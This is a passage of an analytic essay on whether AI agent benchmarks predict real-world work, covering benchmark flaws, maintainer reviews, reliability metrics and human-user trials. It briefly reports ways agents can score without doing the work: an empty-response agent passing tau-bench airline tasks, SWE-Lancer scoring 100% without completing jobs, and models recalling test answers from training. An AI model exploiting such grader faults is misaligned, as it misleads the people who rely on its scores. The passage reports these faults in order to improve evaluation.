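The Enigmata researchers saw no such wider benefit in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they used for most of their experiments. Its AIME score rose from 16.6% to 62.0% during early training on correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, half of them to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of puzzles and mathematics then raised its score on Enigmata's puzzles from 46.6% to 62.6%, but its AIME score fell to 60.6%.

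Some of those puzzles had faults. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses them, reports that the checking program for two puzzle types accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid. The crosswords contained made-up filler letters. These faults make the puzzle scores less reliable, but they shouldn't have inflated the gains in mathematics.

### From games to agent tasks

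The results so far all come from questions that a model answers without acting. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on small interactive games and then tested it on other tasks, including WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. One copy practiced Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck in a corner, and another practiced a miniature Tetris.

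| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same board size as in training | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

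Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, nearly tripled the model's score on WebShop, a simulated online shopping task. This is the most direct evidence that practice on an abstract puzzle can improve an agent at a realistic task. But the model improved a lot on the 2D version of Blocksworld and not at all on the text version, which suggests that it didn't simply become a better planner. It may have become better at reading grids. The training also made it worse at database queries.

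WebShop has no grid to read, but the model could have improved there just by getting used to working in turns. It saw the same style of prompt in training and testing, and a model that succeeds only 7% of the time may often be failing for simple reasons, such as badly written actions. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters almost never succeeded on WebShop at first, but reached 34.4% after only 20 steps of training on it. Learning this fast suggests the model mostly needed practice with the interface. Any interactive task might have given the Qwen model some of that practice, and the main lmgame-Bench experiment didn't include a copy trained on something other than a game.

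Liu, Guan and colleagues trained the Llama model for 150 steps in one of four environments and tested it in the other three, repeating each experiment three times. The environments were WebShop, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid), ALFWorld, which has household tasks, and SciWorld, which has similar tasks set in a laboratory. Training on Sokoban prepared the model for SciWorld better than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld is much more like SciWorld.

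They attribute this to two features of the training environment: how much information the agent has to read at each step and how hard the planning is. They used only four environments, which is too few to establish this, but they also tested the first feature directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training. The agent then consistently did better in environments it hadn't trained in.

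However, in the study's early experiments, scores in unfamiliar environments fell as training went on, and the study is mainly about limiting that loss. Training on Sokoban may have given better results because it caused a smaller loss, not because it taught the model anything about laboratory work.

Sokoban is also closer to agent work than a logic grid is, because it is interactive, like the ARC-AGI-3 games, though its content is abstract. *Logic-RL*, *SynLogic*, *Enigmata* and *REASONING GYM* all trained models on static puzzles, and none reports results on agent tasks. Transfer from static puzzles could easily be weaker than from Sokoban, since training on abstract problems in the ContextHub experiment carried over poorly even to the same logic in real-world wording.

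Training on more realistic tasks is an alternative to training on puzzles. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which training on long office tasks that included no software work raised a model's score on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. In another of the group's experiments, training a model to follow constraints within a single reply raised its score for remembering instructions during a conversation by 22 points. Static training can therefore improve behavior in an interactive setting, at least when both require much the same skill.

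These experiments don't show what puzzle training would do for a leading model. A small model can gain a lot by learning to finish its answers and write valid actions, which leading models already do. Seed1.5-Thinking, the largest model in these experiments, gained less than two points on every test. But some of the training was very short, and a developer could use far more puzzles, and many more kinds, than any of these studies did.

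### Letting the same model reason for longer

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before each answer or action. Changing this setting doesn't change the model's knowledge or training, so experiments that vary it avoid some of the problems with the training studies. If agents fail mainly because they reason too little, a higher setting should help.

In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, extended thinking greatly improved Claude Opus 4.6's results when it had to solve each puzzle in one attempt, but barely helped when it could check its moves as it went. Feedback seems to have replaced much of the need to think ahead, though the comparison is rough because the scores with and without extended thinking cover different numbers of puzzles.

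The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many models through a range of agent tests, compared o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high reasoning. The higher setting didn't improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Chance could explain why 21 of the 36 comparisons showed no improvement at the higher reasoning setting, so the result doesn't show that reasoning made the agents worse. Suppose each comparison used 50 tasks, as the τ-bench airline test does, and the agents succeeded about half the time. If the setting made no difference, about 19 comparisons would show no improvement, counting ties. If the higher setting always added five points, about 12 would. The actual figure of 21 fits no effect better than a steady five-point gain, though there could have been larger gains on some tests and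 losses on others.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) later identified three errors in the leaderboard's results for the τ-bench airline tasks, and the maintainers reproduced and disclosed the errors. Those tasks are only one of the leaderboard's tests, so the errors probably don't explain the overall pattern.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) proposes that more reasoning might not help because an agent can keep deliberating when it should act and look at the result. In the refund case, the agent would weigh up the traveller's possible reasons for cancelling instead of asking, even though only the traveller knows the real one.

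The researchers scored 4,018 records of agents trying to fix software problems by how much the agents overthought. Agents that overthought more fixed fewer problems, and reasoning models scored nearly three times as high for overthinking as other models. This doesn't show that overthinking causes failure, since a difficult bug can make an agent both think longer and fail more often.

They also tried generating two solutions to each problem at low reasoning effort and keeping the one with less overthinking. This fixed 27.3% of the problems for $800 in total, 43% less than high reasoning effort cost. Both solutions were for the same problem, so differences in difficulty don't affect the choice between them. But overthinking could still be a symptom of being stuck, because a stuck agent has more to deliberate about. High reasoning effort also fixed slightly more problems than this method, so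 in this experiment more reasoning raised the cost but didn't hurt performance.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and evidence on newer ones is mixed. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested two coding agents at several effort levels. At higher effort, the agents clearly processed more text and wrote longer programs, but only some measures of quality improved, and an agent's more expensive runs weren't consistently better. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, reasoning greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness, but only slightly in its provider's harness, where the score was already near the maximum.

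The effect of more reasoning therefore depends on the task and the harness, which makes it harder to predict agent performance from puzzle scores. If a developer reports puzzle results at the highest reasoning setting and a customer runs the agent at a cheaper one, the puzzle score doesn't measure the model at the setting the customer uses.

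## Checks on whether agent tests predict work outside the test

The earlier comparisons judged puzzle tests by how well they predict agent scores. But agent tests have a limited set of tasks and an automatic grader. If their scores don't predict performance on real work, a puzzle test that predicts those scores isn't much use either.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, one of the four agent tests in the PACE study, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a real report of a bug or missing feature that a programmer later resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else.

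OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen out faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

One reason was that many faulty problems had survived the screening. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests require details that the report never mentioned. In one case, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for features that nobody asked for.

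The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the problems, and each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some of them. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of these, it recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the setting that the hidden tests required.

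The faults OpenAI found affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a testing firm, lists a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026. If Vals AI used the same tests, Opus 5 failed only 15 problems and passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. A model can sometimes guess a missing detail from the project's conventions, so this doesn't prove that Opus 5 remembered the answers. But remembering them could easily have helped, and it wouldn't help with a company's private code.

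Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified because scores are saturated, and Epoch AI's page on the test labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI removes each project's later history and blocks internet access so that agents can't look up the human solution, but neither step removes what a model learned in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, as before, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it is hard to know how much reflects better programming.

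### Faults in other agent tests

Other agent tests have similar problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether completing a task in ten popular agent tests required the ability being tested (task validity), and whether the grader recorded a success only when the agent had completed the task (outcome validity). Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity.

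Zhu and colleagues give the τ-bench airline test as an example. When the policy forbids what a customer wants, the correct end state is an unchanged database, as it would be for the traveller in the refund example whose meeting had moved. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks. They found that an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did.

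This fault affects rankings as well as scores, because it favors agents that refuse too often. Other faults were just as serious. On SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points because it ran their code on too few kinds of input.

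Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its recommendations to designers include keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and investigating when agents fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. They applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test then under development, and reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Later designers have used the checklist on their own tests. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. A separate agent scores them on data they can't see, and another checks each run's record for signs of cheating. The main gap the paper reports against the checklist is that no human researchers attempted the same tasks.

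A test could satisfy the whole checklist and still be a poor guide to real work, because the checklist only helps to show that an agent really did the tasks in the test, not that doing them predicts success at anything else.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Researchers can supplement an automatic grader by asking the people who would have to accept the work. In an open-source project, these are the maintainers, who review each proposed change (a pull request, or PR) and decide whether to merge it into the main code. They care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions, as well as whether it works.

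For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents. The agents had attempted 95 problems with each of five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

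On average, the agents passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the problems, but their adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written.

A gap like this wouldn't change how the models rank if maintainers rejected the same share of every model's work. But METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, even though Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of problems (60, 61 and 63). The automatic score therefore missed a difference that would matter to someone choosing between them.

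Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only one problem. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI's engineers looked only at problems that were difficult for o3, and they were looking for tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not a model had written such a solution.

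Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying maintainers. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. But the gap may be wider on larger jobs. An earlier METR study used 18 tasks whose human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with 17 here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of those tasks, but METR judged none of its solutions ready to merge.

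### Writing the maintainers' standards into the test

Having maintainers review every change would be slow and expensive, so Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has them write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For each task, they listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the further criteria it meets. Ordinary programs check most of the behavior, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

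In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The result looks the same on screen, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. This solution fails the maintainer's criteria, though it would pass a test that only compared the output.

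The second version, which Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced in October, has larger tasks and expects agents to work out more for themselves. If the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, the agent should fix both. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is 49.1%, by Fable 5.2. Cognition's own comparison, from before that model's release, shows how eight models did on the old and new versions:

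| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Rank | FrontierCode 2.0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |

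The rank correlation is 0.83, so the old version predicted the order on the new one quite well, but it was much less useful for predicting the gaps in score. SWE-2 was about three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the old version and 19 points behind on the new one.

Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further training in coding. SWE-2 scores about six points higher than Kimi K3 on both versions of the test, which suggests that the training did more than teach it to do well on the older tests. The gain put SWE-2 ahead of three closely bunched models on the old version, but left it behind all three on the new one, where scores are more spread out.

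Results on other coding tests differ in a similar way. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 is within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 but scores 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, where Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. A company that compared the two models only on FrontierCode would have missed this gap.

FrontierCode's scores are still predictions of what maintainers would do, since maintainers don't read each solution. Lu and colleagues report that it makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading tests. But Cognition keeps the tasks private, which guards against contamination and also makes its claims harder to check. Cognition also has an interest in the results, because the ranking includes its own model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

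### Succeeding every time

All of these scores are averages, which don't show whether an agent would succeed again if it repeated the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this for τ-bench called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If it succeeded in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For example, an agent that succeeded in six of eight attempts has 15 pairs of successes among 28 possible pairs, so its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The final figure is the average over all tasks.

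An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has only a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.8^8). To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need about a 98.7% chance of success on each attempt.

Another agent might always succeed on 80% of the tasks and always fail on the rest. Its average success rate is the same, but its pass^8 is 80%. An airline would probably prefer this agent, because it could learn which requests the agent can't handle and send those to staff. A programmer who can check eight attempts and keep one that works would prefer the first agent, which is almost certain to succeed at least once on any task.

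*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also uses τ-bench to measure consistency, partly because errors can build up over its long conversations. But an agent can be consistent on a test without being good at the job. The agent that returned nothing would pass the same 38% of the airline tasks every time, so its pass^8 would also be 38%.

### A competition with a hidden second round

Running the same agents on new tasks directly tests whether their ranking carries over. The organizers of a 2025 industrial maintenance competition did this with agents that had to plan and carry out jobs such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the competition's public ranking with a hidden one.

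Every team had to use the model Llama 3 70B. Teams could change how the agent planned its work in the planning track, and how it carried out a plan in the execution track. The public round had 11 scenarios. The hidden round had 11 new ones about types of equipment that hadn't appeared in the public round.

Of 149 registered teams, 20 had planning entries in the hidden round and 13 had execution entries. The rank correlation between the public and hidden rounds was 0.69 for planning and -0.13 for execution. In the execution track, the public leader's score fell from 72.73% to 45.45% in the hidden round, while two teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%.

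With only 11 scenarios, these large-looking drops and rises correspond to a fall from eight successes to five and a rise from five to seven. The 13 teams shared only five different public scores. For a team that succeeds about half the time, chance gives each score a standard error of about 15 points.

Closely bunched scores could therefore explain much of the result. Suppose the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and carried over perfectly to the hidden scenarios. With 15 points of noise in each round, the expected correlation would be only about 0.31 (10² / (10² + 15²)). The 95% confidence interval for the execution track includes that value, running from about -0.64 to 0.45. The public ranking was a poor guide to the hidden one, but the result doesn't show that the agents' abilities failed to transfer.

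It is also of little help in choosing a model, since the entries differed only in the software around the model. A comparison of different models would probably have covered a wider range of ability, as PACE did.

Another weakness of the official ranking was that one part of the final score, which was supposed to count for 10%, had almost no effect. The organizers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams.

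### A proposal to rank agents by how well their results transfer

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, use the competition to argue that leaderboards should not rank agents by average score alone. They want rankings based on predictive validity, by which they mean how closely results on the original tasks agree with results on new ones. They propose three checks:

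1. **Held-out tasks.** Set aside a random part of the test and see whether the ranking on the rest predicts the ranking on this part.
2. **New types of task.** Rank the agents on some kinds of equipment and test them on another, for example on hydraulic pumps after chillers.
3. **Altered wording.** Rephrase the requests, rename the equipment, describe dates differently or add irrelevant details, without changing what the agent has to do.

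The second and third checks can change scores a lot. In a related test the paper describes, success fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors. In another comparison, it fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests were as vague as those an equipment operator might write. The second drop resembles what happened when researchers reworded logic puzzles, so realistic content alone does not make a test robust to changes in wording. It is unclear from either result whether the ranking of agents would change.

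The paper also sketches a score for each agent:

PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in rank across the checks) − γ × (spread of scores across tasks)

The Greek letters are weights that researchers would have to choose using data. The last term uses the interquartile range, the distance between the score a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the score three quarters of the way up. It could give odd results when tasks are simply passed or failed, because the distance is then 1 for an agent that passes 26% to 74% of them and 0 for an agent that passes fewer or more. An agent at 74% would get the full penalty, while agents at 20% and 76% would get none.

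Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues set out in advance what would count against their position. One condition for supporting it is a rank correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three checks. A small test can meet this condition too easily, because noise alone can push the correlation below 0.85. In the example with perfect transfer, the correlation was 0.31. To expect a correlation of 0.85 under the same assumptions, the organizers would need about 140 tasks in each round instead of 11.

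The paper describes the existing evidence as "too thin to confirm" its position. It reports no new experiments, and nearly all its evidence comes from one family of industrial tests. It cites one broader result, by Bandel and colleagues (2026), who found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 between pairs of agent tests. All three proposed checks stay within a single test, so passing them would show only that one part of a benchmark predicts another. The paper has no data on outcomes at work, such as how often human operators have to overrule an agent.

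### Tests based on paid work

Other designers have started from work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The model receives a request, often with files attached, and must produce the finished document. Other professionals in the same occupation compare its work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

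When GDPval came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI cites GDPval's private tasks and human graders as good ways to avoid the problems of SWE-bench Verified, though both make the test expensive.

GDPval has real-world content, but its format is fairly close to that of a puzzle test. The request includes most of the facts, and the model submits its work once, with no chance to ask questions or respond to comments. In one experiment, OpenAI left out some of the background, and GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was missing.

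The Remote Labor Index (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and game development. The projects took the original freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. People compare the agent's result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

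The best agent at launch, Manus, completed six projects (2.5%) to this standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed five each, and GPT-5 completed four, so the ranking could have changed if the judges had assessed one or two projects differently. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the contrast with GDPval from about the same time is still informative. GDPval also uses paid work, yet the best model matched experts on nearly half of it.

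The difference probably has several causes. The freelance projects are longer and often involve video or three-dimensional models, and one corrupted file can make the result unacceptable. GDPval covers more office work and accepts any result that graders like as much as the human version. An employer needs to know which test is closer to its own work before using either score. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that need discussions with the client, so neither test covers the part of the refund case where the agent had to ask the traveller for a reason.

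### Task length and messiness

METR's time horizon puts tasks on a common scale: how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on mostly software-related tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating the agents' success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was about an hour. For an 80% chance of success, the tasks had to be about a quarter as long.

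The scale is easier to relate to work than a percentage on a test, but horizons have become harder to measure as agents have improved. In February 2026 METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone, conditions that change while the agent works, and information the agent has to look for. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the other half, so results on tidy tasks may overstate what agents can do at a given time more than how fast they are improving.

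METR's later study with maintainers found weak evidence that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, but it was much smaller when METR included only models that had been the best of their time. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates improved faster than test scores.

Even the messier half of the tasks was not very messy, since no task scored above 8 out of 16 and the average across all tasks was 3.2. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The results therefore can't show whether the same trend holds for the messiest work.

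The human times also depend on who does the task. On a few problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success fit the contractors' times better. At those ratios, an agent with a 14.5-hour horizon based on newcomers' times could replace only about one to three hours of work by someone who already knows the code.

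## Trials and records of AI in real use

Workplace records and trials with human users include the person who asks for the work and has to use the result, who is missing even from tests based on paid work.

### Chatbots and medical advice

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a severe headache on a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine.

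The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), a press release, and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
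| People using their usual methods | 47.0% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than people without one, and about equally good at choosing what to do.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65% to 73% of chats, well below their scores when tested alone. According to VentureBeat, one participant with symptoms of gallstones told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed.

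Two other participants described the same kind of brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that one mentioned a "terrible headache" and the other had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever". The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that GPT-4o told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to the emergency room. The wording differs only slightly, but a headache that starts suddenly is one of the main warning signs of a brain hemorrhage. GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how quickly the headache began, just as the airline agent has to ask why a traveller is cancelling.

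More accuracy was lost after the models had answered. Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that the models suggested 2.2 conditions on average and participants adopted 1.33, of which only about a third were right. People without medical training have little basis for telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

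The trial therefore measured at least two things that the models' scores alone did not: whether the model gets the facts it needs, which is partly the model's job, and whether the user can recognize and follow good advice, which depends on both the user and how clearly the model explains itself.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

The Oxford researchers also checked whether the models' scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, would have predicted how well people did when using them. The exam score was higher than the users' score in 26 of 30 comparisons, and heise online reports that users sometimes scored below 20% with models that scored above 80% on the exam.

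The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which was closer to the human result than the models' scores alone but still far too high. The agent test τ-bench also uses a language model to play the customer. A simulated customer may explain a problem more clearly than a real one would. The overestimate could be smaller on τ-bench, though, because the agent cancels the booking itself and the customer doesn't have to pick the right answer from a list.

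In the heise online article, Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg objects that the models' scores alone are misleading because people experienced with language models probably wrote the queries. This is a fair criticism of using the scores to forecast performance in real use, and it applies to most benchmarks, whose questions are also complete and carefully worded.

The participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have, and real patients might describe their symptoms better or worse. The models date from 2024, and the researchers used them without the instructions that a chat service normally adds. Newer products still have some of the same problems. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in more than half of the emergency cases.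 When the description of a borderline case included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms, the advice often changed, usually toward less urgent care.

The trial is strong evidence that static scores can greatly overstate how much a chatbot helps people. It provides much less evidence about whether those scores rank models correctly. On their own, the three models named a relevant condition in 90.8% to 99.2% of cases, so close to the maximum that the static test barely separated them.

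### Smaller gaps between models

Two other experiments compared models that differed more from each other. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, covering mathematics, physics and moral judgment. They tested each model alone, then had people answer the same questions while chatting with one of the two. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer.

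Tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The gap was nine points when people could use the chatbot from the start, and five when they tried each question themselves first. People often left out part of the question, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, but they sometimes caught the chatbot's mistakes, and Llama made more of those.

The model that did better alone also did better with users, so the static test ranked the two correctly but exaggerated the difference. It predicted accuracy on individual questions poorly: the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with a user was only about 0.45. If users had made no difference, the correlation would have been about 0.9 because of random variation.

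In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 AI models or no AI. The participants did tasks from their own professions, such as interpreting a statistical test or evaluating contracts, and experts graded the work on a scale from 0 to 7.

On the analysis and writing tasks, models working alone did better when they had been trained with more computing power, and the best averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, a score that hardly changed with the strength of the model. People using the strongest models therefore produced worse work than those models did alone.

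Merali concludes that people limit what strong models achieve. The pay may have contributed to this, because participants received $15 per task and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so someone who cared mainly about speed had a reason to stop early. Each year of model progress did cut the time per task by about 8%.

AI also raised earnings much less on tasks that involved tools, such as making slides or emailing a chart. But the participants used chatbots with little or no access to tools and had to do those steps themselves, so this result does not test agents.

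### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known software trial is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, usually the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

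The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so it could have been very small.

Random assignment makes the METR study better evidence about cause than most workplace data, but only for the tasks that developers entered. One participant wrote in a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that they held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant also warned that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance.

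Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect.

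By then, the selection problem had become much worse. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but a developer who submits only the tasks AI doesn't speed up will show no saving. Lower pay may also have put people off, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR considers its estimates too low and is redesigning the study.

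Both trials measured developers working with AI on projects that had their own standards, so the results depend on the model, the developer and the project.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

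| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer slightly more than doubled, but the increase may not all have been due to AI. To estimate AI's share, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for how much output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises by a factor of 1.8 while those colleagues' output rises by a factor of 1.2, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.8/1.2, or 1.5.

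The main estimate from He and colleagues is 1.46. The first use of AI brought a jump of about 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more. This later gain is less certain because productive developers also use more AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

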